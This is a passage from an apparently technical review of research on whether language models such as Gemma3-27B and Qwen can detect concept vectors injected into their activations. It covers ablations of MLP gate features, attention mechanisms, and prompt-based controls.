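The swaps also can't rule out that detection depends on a single direction other than $d$. If it depended on some direction $w$ at an angle to $d$, part of $w$ would lie in the residual, and both swaps would have an effect. Macar and colleagues repeated the experiment with the direction that best predicts detection rates in a ridge regression, a linear fit that penalizes large weights. Swapping the residual had an even larger effect this time, lowering the detection rate for success concepts from 65.3% to 31.6%, while swapping the projection lowered it only to 49.6%. But a fit to 500 concepts in a space of 5,376 dimensions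 gives only a rough estimate of the best direction, so a better one may exist.

### Pushing in opposite directions

Macar and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't require finding the direction. For a pair of concepts A and B, they injected A − B and, separately, B − A. A one-sided threshold on any single direction can respond to at most one of these injections, because they shift the activation by opposite amounts along that direction. Gemma detected both injections in 23.3% of 1,000 pairs of success concepts and 3.2% of 1,000 pairs of failure concepts.

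That is good evidence against a one-sided projection, though a detector that responded to large values of either sign along one axis would also catch both opposites. Gemma doesn't behave like that along $d$, where concepts on the positive side tend to succeed and those on the negative side tend to fail. When the researchers removed $d$ from the success vectors and took the three main axes of what was left, pushing in either direction along any of the three could trigger detection. These axes run roughly from casual to formal, from concrete to abstract, and from emotions to careers. So Gemma seems to have a one-sided response along its most important axis and two-sided responses along several others, a pattern that none of the three simple detectors produces by itself.

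An experiment on Claude Opus 4.1 gives some support for a two-sided response. Lindsey injected the negatives of concept vectors, and at a strength of 4 they worked about as well as the originals. "Minus bread" has no obvious meaning, and the words Claude named, such as "Pennsylvania" and "mirror", showed no pattern. Lindsey suspects Claude made up the words but thinks the detection may still be real.

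### Vector length and downstream features

Vector length explains almost none of the difference in detection rate between concepts in Gemma. Across the 500 vectors, Macar and colleagues found a correlation of −0.151 between length and detection rate, so longer vectors were detected slightly less often. The correlation changed to +0.161 when they controlled for position along $d$. Controlling for length barely weakened the link between $d$ and detection, from 0.592 to 0.550.

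The vector lengths typically varied by only about a fifth around their mean, so this test can't show what a much larger difference would do. Strength clearly matters, since Gemma's detection rate was more than three times as high at a strength of 4 as at 2. But the test rules out the explanation that Gemma detects garlic and misses silk because the silk vector is shorter.

The researchers also tested how well different measurements predict a concept's detection rate. They report $R^2$ on concepts that were not used to fit the prediction. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in detection rate between concepts that the prediction accounts for.

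| Predictor | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Position along $d$ | 0.309 |
| The whole concept vector, in a linear fit | 0.444 |
| 4,500 transcoder features from layers 38–61 | 0.624 |

Macar and colleagues conclude that Gemma performs a nonlinear computation with many dimensions on top of the injected vector. They are probably right, but the gap between 0.444 and 0.624 is weaker evidence for this than the opposite-direction test. The linear fit may fall short of the best linear prediction because there are more dimensions than concepts. The network also produces its "Yes" or "No" in the later layers, so features there should predict the answer well under almost any mechanism, including ones that don't compare activations with the context.

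### Whether the context sets the baseline

None of these tests varies the context, which is central to Lindsey's hypothesis. But Macar and colleagues measured where ordinary prompts fall along $d$, and the results suggest how context might play a role. Prompts about concrete objects, coding and science lie far on the positive side, while prompts about abstract concepts and questions about what a language model is lie far on the negative side.

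The injection prompt asks a language model about its own thoughts, so Gemma's activations are probably on the negative side before the injection. Injecting "garlic" would push them away from the side where the context puts them, while injecting "irony" would push them further in the same direction. This fits one of Gemma's replies to an injection of "irony", in which it denied any injected thought but said the exercise made it feel "like a character in a philosophical joke". The concept influenced the reply but blended in with the subject of the conversation.

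Results from Claude Opus 4.1 count against this explanation. The model answered nearly the same prompt and did best on abstract nouns, which should be harder to detect if the explanation is right. Either Claude's activations are arranged differently from Gemma's, or the explanation fits Gemma's results partly by coincidence.

Concepts that lie far along $d$ may also get more "yes" answers partly because they simply make Gemma bolder. When Macar and colleagues pushed Gemma along $d$ on everyday prompts, a judge model rated the replies as more enthusiastic and assertive and less cautious, but no more surprised. The researchers then recomputed the success-minus-failure direction from activations at layer 45, eight layers after the injection. Pushing along this version made the replies more assertive and also noticeably more surprised. Something between the two layers seems to add a signal of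 novelty that the concept vectors don't contain, as an anomaly detector there would.

A more direct test would repeat the injections in conversations on different topics. In a discussion of cooking, the concept of garlic should become harder to detect and the concept of irony easier. Macar and colleagues varied the framing of the question and the format of the dialogue in their prompts, but not the topic.

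### When the prompt does the pushing

Even if a model detects anomalies, its "yes" may not be about its activations in particular. Singh and colleagues observe that in Lindsey's experiment, "my activations were altered" and "my current state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so accuracy can't show which of the two a model is reporting.

The researchers added a third condition, called "gaslight", to test whether the model detects altered activations or oddity in general. The prompt opens with lines such as "You are obsessed with sushi" and "Everything revolves around sushi", followed by the usual description of the experiment. This text pushes the model toward a concept, but the researchers add nothing to its activations. Only a detector of general oddity should respond on these trials.

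The researchers used 32 concepts and two versions of the task. In the two-way version, the model says whether the experimenter injected a thought. The three-way version adds a third possible answer, that the experimenter manipulated the prompt. They tested five models, including those in the appendix: Llama 3.1 70B and 8B, Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-32B and Gemma 3 27B.

On the two-way task, Llama 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, detecting a fair number of injections with few false positives. Singh and colleagues remark that if this were evidence of introspection, Llama 70B would be substantially better at it than Claude. But on many gaslight trials, both models also said that the experimenter had injected a thought. Gemma was the most striking case, reporting an injection on 48.5% of gaslight trials but only 10.9% of real injection trials and no ordinary trials. Qwen2.5-72B almost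 never reported an injection.

The two-way figures are hard to interpret, because a model that has just read "You are obsessed with sushi" has no accurate option to choose. "You injected a thought" is arguably the closer of the two. The three-way task removes this excuse, and the models still did poorly. With the wording that states the task as a plain instruction, Llama 70B was near chance and favored the injection answer, while Qwen3-32B mostly answered that nothing had happened. Llama 70B did better with a conversational wording:

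| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

Singh and colleagues emphasize the middle row, where Llama chose injection and prompt manipulation almost equally often, as if it had detected only that something was unusual.

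The bottom row doesn't fit that reading well. A general detector of oddity should respond strongly to about twenty lines of obsessive text, but Llama answered that nothing had happened on 55% of those trials, compared with 21.5% of injection trials. It also chose "injection" more than twice as often after a real injection as after a manipulated prompt, so its answers depended somewhat on the source, though they were far from reliable. The manipulated text is visible in the prompt, so missing it can't be a failure of introspection, and some of the errors must come from difficulty with the task itself.

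Two features of the design may also have made the injections harder to recognize. First, Singh and colleagues shrank each vector to length one, except in Gemma, and multiplied it by at most 8, whichever layer they injected it into. Activations usually grow longer with depth, so the search for the best layer may have favored early ones. The best setting for Llama 70B was layer 2 of 80, where a change to the stream is still close to a change of input word. Lindsey's and Macar's injections went in past the middle of the network. Second, the model had to begin its answer with a number, and Macar and colleagues found that a rigid answer format suppresses detection in Gemma, though not in the much larger Qwen3-235B. Singh and colleagues show convincingly that success on the two-way task doesn't establish sensitivity to activations in particular, but their results are less informative about what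 a larger model could tell apart with injections in later layers.

Zou and colleagues ran a related control in their ten-position task. They injected nothing and replaced one of the ten candidate words with the concept word or a random word. Their three models picked out the replaced position on at most about 11% of trials in any setting, so changing the text doesn't produce the reports that injection does. But the control is a fairly weak test, because the ten candidates don't form a sentence and one more unrelated word among them is hardly an anomaly.

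### Whether detecting an anomaly counts as introspection

Singh and colleagues also object that introspection in the strong sense requires second-order computation, meaning that the model has a state that represents something about another of its states, such as "my normal representation was altered". Suppose a network outputs "my activations were altered" whenever the length of an activation exceeds a threshold. Its reports could be highly accurate, but the threshold only causally links a property of the activation to a sentence. Similarly, a metal strip in a thermostat bends reliably with temperature, but saying that it represents the temperature adds little to an explanation of how it works. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect score on the three-way task would leave open whether the model introspects in this sense.

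Zou and colleagues reply that anomaly detection can itself be a form of introspection. They adopt Lindsey's criteria, which require a report to be accurate, to depend causally on the internal state, and to do so without relying on text the model has already written. The model must also register the state internally and report from that, rather than translate the state directly into words. Detecting an internal change can meet all four criteria. Lindsey also allows for this, saying that the model may register only one property of a thought, such as that it is unusual in context.

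An experiment by Zou and colleagues bears on the last criterion. They reset a group of middle-layer attention heads to their no-injection outputs, while other heads still carried information about which position had changed. The models then mostly answered "none". If the disturbance translated directly into a position label, the location information should have been enough for the models to name the position.

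This shows that reporting takes at least two steps, but it doesn't show the second-order computation that Singh and colleagues require. A length threshold that switches a separate pointer on and off would give the same result, and they would count neither part as representing anything about the model's own states. The two groups disagree partly about the word "introspection". Both accept that the models respond to something about their activations, but Singh and colleagues reserve the word for a narrower set of mechanisms. They concede that they have no direct test for introspection in this narrower sense.

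They do list evidence that would strengthen the case. The signal should respond to different kinds of internal abnormality, and experimenters should be able to separate what it supposedly represents from the cue that triggers it, for instance by testing unaltered activations that are long and altered ones of normal length. The rest of the network should also use the signal as information about its own processing. If it does, an injection might make a model express less confidence in its answers even when nobody has mentioned injected thoughts.

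## A two-stage MLP circuit that suppresses the default "No"

The tests on concept vectors rule out a one-sided response to any single direction in Gemma3-27B, but they don't identify the parts of the network that turn an injection into a report. Macar and colleagues went on to trace those parts and arrived at a circuit of MLP features. With the injection at layer 37 of 62, it works as follows:

1. The researchers add the concept vector to the residual stream at layer 37.
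2. A very large number of features in the following layers become more active as the injection gets stronger. They are most common in layer 38, the first layer after the injection. Macar and colleagues call them evidence carriers.
3. The carriers' outputs reduce the activity of a much smaller group, the gate features, in layers 45 to 61.
4. Without an injection, the gate features raise the logit of "No". When they go quiet, "No" loses its lead and Gemma can report an injected thought.

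No step in this sequence pushes Gemma toward "Yes". The injection works by switching off features that would otherwise have produced a denial.

### Finding the layers that matter

Macar and colleagues first tested whole MLP layers. On trials with an injection, they replaced the output of each MLP layer after the injection, one layer at a time, with its average output on trials without an injection. Replacing layer 45's output had the largest effect, lowering detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. They also did the reverse, copying one component's output from a trial with an injection into a trial without one. The layer-45 MLP was the only component that raised detection significantly. Layer 45 also mattered most when they injected at layer 29 instead, so the most important layer isn't simply a fixed distance after the injection.

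The drop from 39.0% to 24.2% still leaves more than 60% of the detections in place. Layer 45 contributes more than any other MLP layer, but much of the detection must depend on other parts of the model.

Resetting attention layers one at a time barely changed detection. The researchers then took the 50 attention heads in layers 38 to 61 that a gradient-based score ranked highest. For each head, they trained simple classifiers on the residual stream just before and just after the head added its output, to predict whether Gemma usually detects the injected concept. Accuracy changed by an average of −0.1 ± 0.3 percentage points, so the heads didn't make the concepts Gemma usually detects easier to tell apart from the others.

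This null result makes sense for the task, because the concept vector is already present where Gemma chooses its answer. The result doesn't extend to Zou and colleagues' ten-position task, which can't be done without attention.

Even for Gemma, the tests could miss a function that several attention layers share, because resetting one layer leaves the others working. Macar and colleagues accept that redundant circuits are possible, and their attribution method attributes part of the effect to attention in layers 39 and 61.

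### The gate features

The researchers examined the MLP layers with Gemma Scope 2, a public set of transcoders from Google DeepMind with about 262,000 features per layer. Each feature has an encoder, the direction it reads from the layer's input, and a decoder, the direction it writes to the output. The feature's activation determines how much it writes.

They found gate candidates with a measure called direct logit attribution. Let $a_f$ be the activation of feature $f$, $w_f$ its decoder direction, and $u_{\text{Yes}}$ and $u_{\text{No}}$ the directions that the unembedding step uses to score the two words. Then

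$$\text{score}(f)=a_f\; w_f\cdot(u_{\text{Yes}}-u_{\text{No}})$$

A feature's score is its activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with the "Yes"-minus-"No" direction. For example, an activation of 200 and a dot product of −0.01 give a score of −2. If an injection cuts the activation to 50, the score rises to −0.5, and the feature supports "No" less strongly. The 200 features with the most negative scores became the gate candidates. The score measures only a feature's direct effect on the output, not its effects through later layers.

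The top-ranked gate is feature 9959 in layer 45 (L45 F9959). In ordinary text, it is most active just before an emphatic "no", as in "say no" or "oh no", or before the answer "No" in an FAQ. Another gate, L50 F167, is most active before "no" in set phrases such as "look no further" and "to no avail". Both look like general features for producing the word "no" rather than features for denying that one has thoughts. This would fit Lindsey's suggestion that the mechanism developed for some other use. However, the labels come from Claude Opus 4.5, which read only the 20 passages where each feature was most active, and a feature may do other things at lower activations.

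L45 F9959 is most active when there is no injection. Its activation falls as the injection gets stronger, whether the researchers add the concept vector or subtract it. The activation forms an upside-down V when plotted against injection strength, with subtraction counted as negative strength. Its correlation with the size of the injection is −0.851. L50 F167 has a sharper peak, with less variation between concepts.

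"Ablating" a gate here doesn't mean setting it to zero, which would make a "Yes" more likely. Macar and colleagues instead reset the feature to its value without an injection, when it was active, so ablating a gate switches the default denial back on. To move a feature from its current activation $a_f$ to a target $T_f$, they added

$$\Delta_f=(T_f-a_f)\,w_f$$

to the layer's output at the last token before the reply. If a gate's activation is 9 without an injection and 2 with one, ablating it on an injected trial adds $7w_f$. Patching it into an ordinary trial subtracts the same amount.

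They ran these interventions on 100 randomly chosen concepts, with ten trials each:

| What they did to the gates | What they measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset them to uninjected values on injected trials | Detection | 39.5% | 10.1% |
| Set them to injected values on trials without an injection | Detection | About 0% | Up to 25.1% |
| Reset them on injected trials, with the "yes" already written | Forced identification | 57.7% | 46.2% |

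Resetting the gates removed about three-quarters of Gemma's detections but only a fifth of its correct identifications, so the injected concept must reach the output by a route that mostly bypasses the gates. The two abilities also differed in the layer sweeps, where detection was best with injections in the middle layers and forced identification kept improving toward the late ones.

In the second row, the researchers quieted the gates without injecting a concept vector, and Gemma still reported an injected thought on up to 25.1% of trials. The state of the gates can therefore produce a report without the concept vector. But 25.1% is well below 39.5%, so some of the injection's effect must go through other features.

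Almost any explanation of detection, including a general weakening of "No", predicts some drop in the first row. Macar and colleagues chose the gates because they write "No", so turning them back up would produce more denials whatever had turned them down. But these explanations don't predict that 200 of the more than six million features in the layers they studied would account for so much of the effect.

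The researchers also tested the 200 features that most strongly promote "Yes". Resetting them made no meaningful difference to detection, and patching them into ordinary trials produced almost no reports. This may be partly because Gemma's successful replies often don't start with "Yes", whereas the published denials all start with "No". After an injection of "chocolate", one reply began "Oh... oh wow. Okay. Yes. I detect something." After "trees", another began "Okay, wow!" At the first token, raising "No" may therefore affect detection much more than raising "Yes". The "Yes"-minus-"No" gap, which the researchers used to choose both groups of features, is thus only a rough measure of detection in Gemma.

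### The evidence carriers

A single transcoder feature can't produce an upside-down V from the injected vector alone. It computes a weighted sum of its inputs and stays at zero until the sum passes a threshold. As the injection goes from strongly negative to strongly positive, the injection's contribution to that sum either only rises or only falls, so the feature's activation can't peak in the middle. Macar and colleagues therefore looked for features between the injection and the gates that could do part of the computation.

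They selected features that met four conditions:

- The activation rises with injection strength.
- It correlates with detection.
- It correlates with forced identification.
- The feature's decoder points against the encoders of the top gates, so that its output lowers their activation.

These conditions are fairly loose, and about 441,000 features met them, roughly 7% of all the features in layers 38 to 61. Some respond to particular subjects. A feature for geological terms is one of the strongest carriers for "granite", and a feature for astronomy is one of the strongest for "constellations". Others are much more general, such as a feature for interjections and informal phrases that is among the top carriers for "bread", "trees", "monuments" and "constellations". This feature seems to match the gushing tone of Gemma's successful replies, though the injection could also cause that tone in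 some other way.

Removing a few of the top carriers had little effect on detection. Resetting all 441,000 lowered it from 38.6% to 13.8%, a slightly smaller drop than resetting 200 gates caused. Patching all of them into ordinary trials raised detection to only about 10.5%. Resetting the carriers lowered forced identification more than resetting the gates did, from 57.7% to 38.3%, which makes sense because many carriers represent the subject of the injected concept.

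A separate experiment measured the carriers' effect on the gates directly. At a strength of 4, the activation of L45 F9959 was between about 1,700 and 2,300 for six example concepts. When the researchers reset its carriers, the gate's activation roughly doubled, to between about 3,800 and 5,950. Resetting only the top 5% of the carriers raised it substantially, while resetting features weakly linked to the gate changed almost nothing. Two other gates, L45 F74631 and L50 F167, gave similar results, and some of their carriers were the same.

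The researchers picked the carriers for this experiment by how much resetting them raised the gate, so the direction of this effect was guaranteed. But that selection didn't guarantee the size of the effect or the lack of any effect from the weakly linked features. Together, these two results are good evidence that the carriers suppress the gate during an injection.

The order of the layers is weaker evidence for a two-stage process, because the way the features were selected would have produced much of that order anyway. A feature can only influence a gate that comes later in the network, so carriers have to come first. Direct logit attribution probably favors late layers, because it selects features that write straight to the output.

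### A toy version

Some made-up numbers show how features that each respond to one sign of an injection can produce a gate that falls for both. Let $x$ be the amount injected along one axis, such as from casual to formal, with negative values for the opposite direction. One carrier responds to large positive values and the other to large negative ones:

$$c_+=\max(0,\;x-1),\qquad c_-=\max(0,\;-x-1)$$

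The gate $G$ is at 9 by default, and each unit of carrier activity lowers it by 3 until it reaches zero:

$$G=\max\bigl(0,\;9-3(c_++c_-)\bigr)$$

Finally, let the gap between the logits of "Yes" and "No" be $g=3-G$, where the 3 stands for everything else that affects the answer.

| $x$ | $c_+$ | $c_-$ | $G$ | $g$ | P(yes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 95% |
| −3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 50% |
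| −2 | 0 | 1 | 6 | −3 | 5% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | −6 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 6 | −3 | 5% |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 95% |

The values in the $G$ column rise and then fall, forming the upside-down V. The model almost never raises a false alarm, because values of $x$ between −1 and 1 don't activate either carrier. Unlike compression, the circuit can also make "Yes" more likely than "No", because switching off the gate removes one negative term from the gap and leaves the rest unchanged.

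With a second axis and two more carriers, the circuit can add weak evidence from both axes. An injection of 2.5 along one axis gives a carrier activity of 1.5, which lowers the gate to 4.5 and produces a "Yes" 18% of the time. An injection of 2.5 along each axis doubles the carrier activity to 3, which lowers the gate to zero and raises the chance of a "Yes" to 95%. This circuit can also respond to both A − B and B − A, as Gemma sometimes does.

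The toy model also shows why resetting a small set of carriers has little effect. Suppose the effect of $c_+$ is divided equally among 1,000 carriers. When $x=4$, each one lowers the gate by only 0.009. Resetting 100 of them raises the gate from 0 to 0.9, and the chance of a "Yes" falls from 95% to 89%. Resetting all 1,000 brings the gate back to 9, and the "Yes" disappears.

Gemma's detection rate rises along a similar S-shaped curve. Macar and colleagues injected artificial vectors on the line running from the average vector of the concepts Gemma tends to miss through the average of those it tends to detect. Gemma reported few injections near the first average, and its detection rate reached 50% slightly past the second, at 1.15 times the distance between the two.

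### Other ways to get the same curve

The argument for an intermediate stage applies to transcoder features, but Gemma's own neurons are less limited because each one multiplies two readings of the residual stream. If one reading is $3-x$ and the other is $3+x$, their product is $9-x^2$, which peaks at $x=0$ and falls on both sides. In principle, one neuron could do what the toy example does with three features, so the upside-down V by itself doesn't prove that there are two stages. The main evidence for two stages is what happened to the gate when the researchers reset the carriers.

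The rescaling step before each layer could also contribute. After a large injection, the concept vector takes up part of the rescaled stream, which weakens whatever normally activates the gate, whether the vector was added or subtracted. But a random vector of the same length would have about the same effect, and an experiment on the same model suggests that random vectors don't produce reports. *Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi et al., 2026) tested whether models that process images can tell an injected concept from something they see. Gemma3-27B was shown a blank gray image while a vector 20% as long as the activation was added at layer 37. It reported 44.7% of the concept vectors and none of 150 random ones. A vector of that size, at right angles to the activation, lengthens it by only about 2%, so rescaling probably explains very little.

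### Trees and monuments

Gemma detected "trees" on 97% of trials and "monuments" on none. The carriers were active for both concepts, and resetting them made the gate L45 F9959 more active in both cases. But the gate tends to stay more active for concepts that Gemma misses. Macar and colleagues conclude that detection fails when the carriers don't suppress the gates enough.

However, a single gate's activation only weakly predicts which concepts Gemma detects. Its correlation with detection is −0.228 for L45 F9959, which accounts for about 5% of the variation, and −0.326 for L45 F74631, which accounts for about 11%. Some weakness is expected if detection depends on the combined output of 200 gates. Correlation also measures how well a straight line fits, so it can understate a relation that is steep in some ranges and flat in others. In the toy example, lowering the gate from 9 to 6 hardly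 changes the chance of a "Yes", but lowering it from 6 to 3 raises that chance from 5% to 50%.

So the weak correlation doesn't refute the explanation, but it leaves room for others. "Monuments" might fail partly because of something other than the gates. One of its top carriers is a feature for uncertainty in news reports, which seems unlikely to encourage a confident "Yes". A direct test would inject "monuments", set the gates to the values they have after an injection of "trees", and see whether Gemma reports a thought. If Gemma still answered "No", insufficient suppression couldn't be the whole reason "monuments" fails.

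### Whether the circuit detects anything

The circuit explains how an injection weakens the default "No". An injection also weakens "No" under the most deflationary account, so the disagreement is over how selective the weakening is. If an injection silenced the gates regardless of the question, the circuit would still explain how "No" weakens, but there would be little reason to call it a detector.

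Answers to factual questions suggest that the effect is selective. In Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues' experiment, injections changed none of the correct "no" answers to "yes" on 100 unrelated questions, and Gemma reported an injection on only 3 of 972 trials without one. But the gates promote "no" in all sorts of ordinary text and may well be active on a question like "Is the Earth flat?" An injection might suppress them there too, while other features representing the relevant facts keep the answer at "no". Recording L45 F9959 during injections on factual questions would show whether this happens.

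The same team also intervened at layer 45 without using transcoders. They took trials that all had an injection and divided them into halves by how strongly Gemma favored "yes" over "no". Subtracting the average layer-45 activation of the lower half from that of the upper half gave a direction that they could add on trials with other concepts. Its effect depended on the prompt:

- When the prompt asked about the injection before asking about the image, Gemma normally reported no injections at all. With the direction added, it reported 80% of them, and on 38.7% of trials it also named the concept correctly without listing it as visible. There was one false alarm on 12 neutral images.
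- With the team's standard prompt, the direction mostly created false alarms. At the same strength, they reached 83%, and Gemma claimed to have thoughts about things like "apple" and "happiness".

The first result is what the gate explanation predicts, with the concept available all along and something late in the network blocking the report. The second resembles what happened when Macar and colleagues quieted the gates without an injection. Both results show that changing the state at layer 45 can change the report, but showing that layer 45 is special would require a comparison with other layers.

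Some prompts can also overcome the default "No" without any intervention. Macar and colleagues numbered their trials in the prompt and found no false positives for numbers 1 to 10, but "Trial 30" reliably led Gemma to report a thought about apples. If the gates usually prevent false positives, they should be less active than usual on that prompt. This prediction would be easy to check, and the test would be useful because the researchers didn't choose the gates with that prompt in mind.

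A harder problem is that the circuit, as traced, has no step that compares activations with what the context predicts. The researchers identified the carriers by how they respond to injection strength in one kind of conversation. A feature for geological terms would presumably also be active in an ordinary conversation about granite. If that were enough to suppress the gates, Gemma should be prone to false alarms when asked about injected thoughts after a discussion of rocks. If Gemma isn't, something must adjust the carriers or the gates to the subject of the conversation, and that part of the mechanism has not been identified. Without it, the circuit detects departures from one particular baseline, and the evidence doesn't support calling it an anomaly detector in Lindsey's sense.

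### How much depends on the tools

Zou and colleagues object to the reliance on transcoders, the use of a language model to judge the replies, and the choice of components by a cutoff on attribution scores. These objections affect some results more than others.

The division into carriers and gates depends on the transcoder, but the layer-45 result doesn't, because the researchers replaced the output of the whole MLP. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) describes a neuron in a Gemma model that lined up with three transcoder features, one that followed its negative outputs and two that followed its positive ones. Such splitting is rare in the transcoders the paper examined, but it means that two carriers that respond to opposite signs may be two halves of one neuron, and that the 441,000 carriers needn't correspond to 441,000 separate parts of the model. The cutoff at 200 gates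 is arbitrary, but the result doesn't depend on that exact number, because the researchers also reset the gates progressively, starting with the top-ranked ones.

The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, decided whether each free-form reply claimed to notice a thought. It was told to count incoherent replies as failures, so an intervention that only garbled Gemma's output would look like a loss of detection. The judge treated incoherent replies the same way in the forced identification test, so garbling would have lowered those scores too. Resetting the gates reduced correct identifications by only a fifth but detections by three-quarters, so garbling could hardly account for the drop in detection. For the carriers, identification fell by a third and detection by nearly two-thirds, so general damage could explain more of the loss.

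The larger limitation is that Macar and colleagues traced the circuit in only one model, Gemma3-27B, which they chose because it has public transcoders. The pattern is weak in the model's base version. Qwen3-235B also detects injections, but it is unknown whether it does so by suppressing features that promote "No". Some related abilities don't seem to need such a circuit. Rubin and colleagues found that the base version of OLMo 3 32B can identify which sentence received an injection, a task with no default "No" to overcome. They note that this task doesn't test yes-or-no detection, so their result limits how widely the gate explanation applies but isn't evidence against it in Gemma.

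## Attention heads that read altered states at earlier positions

The MLP circuit in Gemma3-27B operates at the position where the model begins its answer, so it can respond only to a disturbance present there. When researchers alter activations only at earlier tokens, the disturbance can reach that position only through attention heads that read the altered keys and values.

Attention heads in a transformer can read altered states at earlier positions. The attention hypothesis is, more specifically, that particular heads do this and that their outputs help determine whether the model reports a change.

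### Lindsey's suggestions

Lindsey's explanation for how Claude detects injected thoughts is an anomaly detector, in which attention has no particular role. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* proposes attention heads as possible explanations for three other experiments on Claude.

In one experiment, Lindsey injected a concept such as "bread" into the tokens of an unrelated sentence, then asked Claude either to name the word it was thinking about or to repeat the sentence. Every model he tested did well above chance, so the injection hadn't simply overwritten the text. Lindsey suggests that the two instructions make the model use different attention heads. Heads in early layers might copy the text while later ones retrieve the "thought", or heads in the same layers might read different sets of directions in the same activation. He finds it unsurprising that such heads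 exist and more interesting that the instruction selects the right ones, though models must make this kind of selection in many tasks.

Another experiment extends the test in which researchers write a word into Claude's reply and ask whether Claude meant to say it. Claude normally calls the word an accident. When Lindsey injected the matching concept into Claude Opus 4.1's activations on the text before the reply, the model called the word an accident less often. Injecting the concept afterward, on the question about the word, had no such effect. Claude's answer therefore seems to depend on states stored before the word appeared. Lindsey considers "concordance heads" a natural candidate for the mechanism. In these attention heads, the query would represent the word in the reply, and the key would represent the word the model had been about to produce. A match would give a high attention score.

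In the third, Lindsey told Claude to think about a word, such as "aquariums", while writing an unrelated sentence. Claude's activations on that sentence represented the word more strongly than when he told Claude not to think about it. Lindsey suggests that some heads attend to earlier tokens fairly indiscriminately and so carry the word forward under either instruction. The instruction to think about the word may also mark certain tokens as worth attending to, which would strengthen the word's representation.

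He didn't examine any heads, so all three proposals are untested.

### Injecting only during an earlier turn

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues designed their experiment so that information about the injection could reach the model's answer only through stored keys and values. Their main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, has 64 layers. They added the concept vector at every layer from 21 to 42 while the model processed the first turn, then removed it. In the second turn, they asked whether the model detected an injected thought in its previous message, began the reply with "The answer is", and measured the probability that the next word was "yes". The figures below are averages over nine concepts and come from the November 2026 revision of the paper, which was first released in February.

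With a plain description of the experiment, injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%, so anyone sampling replies would have concluded that the model detects nothing. The researchers then added the abstract of Lindsey's paper and a document explaining how information can travel through stored keys and values. The probability of "yes" after an injection rose to 39.9%, while the false positive rate rose only from 0.2% to 0.8%.

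Under the logit lens, the difference first appears around layer 48, six layers after the last injected one. It peaks between layers 58 and 62, where the probability of "yes" approaches 100% on injected trials. The last two or three layers then reduce it sharply. Lederman and Mahowald saw a similar late drop in two larger models.

The near-100% figure describes unfinished states, so it shows that the information was available well before the output, not that the model had settled on "yes" and then withheld it. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues offer three explanations for the late drop. Training on human feedback may discourage claims about inner states, such claims may be unlikely continuations of the text that models learn from, or an unfamiliar question may lead the model to default to a cautious "no". They tested none of these. They also think Gemma's gate features are a plausible counterpart,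 but didn't check whether Qwen has anything similar.

The experiments also didn't intervene on any attention head. Their design guarantees that attention carries the signal into the second turn, but it doesn't show which heads carry it or what happens between layers 42 and 48. The relevant heads may be in those layers, or earlier heads may retrieve the disturbance and later MLP layers turn it into a "yes".

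### What the prompt contributes

The other prompts make it doubtful that the informative document works by teaching the model how to look at its stored states. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues combined four descriptions of the intervention with six choices of accompanying text. They scored each combination by balanced accuracy, the average of the "yes" probability on injected trials and the "no" probability on the rest.

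The model scored between 42% and 70% with the accurate description, depending on the text. With a vague description that asked only whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", it scored between 68% and 84%, and highest when the accompanying text was meaningless Latin filler. Telling the model, falsely, that the researchers had fine-tuned its weights worked about as well as telling it the truth. Detection evidently doesn't require a correct account of the intervention, and the model probably can't identify what kind of intervention it was.

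The vague question is also easier to answer. A concept still active in the stored states could lead the model to say that something is salient without any step that registers an injection. The researchers accept that this is possible.

The document's effect doesn't carry over reliably to other models, either. Qwen2.5-72B scored 88.6% with the document. Llama 3.3 70B's score fell from 75.2% without a document to 37.9% with this one, mainly because its false positive rate rose to 97%.

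### How much of the concept survives in storage

The same team measured how much the stored states reveal about which concept was injected. They gave the model a numbered list of the nine concepts in shuffled order and read the probabilities of the digits at layer 62. Mutual information summarizes how far the model's choice $\hat c$ narrows down the injected concept $c$:

$$I=\sum_{c,\hat c}P(c,\hat c)\,\log_2\frac{P(c,\hat c)}{P(c)\,P(\hat c)}$$

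The mutual information between the injected concepts and the model's choices is zero if the two are unrelated and $\log_2 9$, or 3.17 bits, if the choices are always right. With the accurate description of the experiment, it was 0.61 bits without a document, roughly equivalent to narrowing nine equally likely concepts to six, and 1.05 bits with the informative document, roughly equivalent to narrowing them to just over four. The best of the 24 prompts reached 1.66 bits, equivalent to just under three.

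A few concepts account for much of this. With the informative document, the readout favored "programming" 99.7% of the time when that concept was injected, but it also gave "programming" an average probability of 43% across all nine injections. It gave "bread" 0.2% whether or not "bread" was injected.

Generic noise couldn't produce this pattern, and neither could a bias toward saying the concept's name, because the answer is a digit whose meaning changes from trial to trial. But the model may retrieve the concept from its stored states without detecting that anything was injected. Yes-or-no detection was at chance on the prompt with the most mutual information. Across all 24 prompts, the correlation between the two measures was 0.68 in Qwen 32B, but only 0.23 and 0.19 in the two larger models, neither distinguishable from zero.

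### Ten words, one of them altered

Zou and colleagues looked for the heads themselves in three small open-weight models. Their prompt lists ten words in the form "TOKEN 0: assess TOKEN 1: explore", and they add a concept vector to one of the words or to none. They compare only the logits of the eleven allowed answers (the ten labels and "none") at the first position of the reply. No language model has to judge the answers, and the tested model has not yet written anything it could use as a clue.

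The labels were digits, letters and number words, each used once in the usual order and once shuffled. The table gives the average over these six versions, with the range in brackets. Layer numbers start at zero, and strength is a multiple of the activation's length.

| Model | Injection layer | Strength | Altered word located | Correct "none" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3 of 36 | 3 | 54.5% (44–65%) | 89.4% (73–97%) |
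| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 of 32 | 6 | 44.3% (27–72%) | 62.8% (13–97%) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0 of 48 | 5 | 66.0% (39–84%) | 87.8% (50–100%) |

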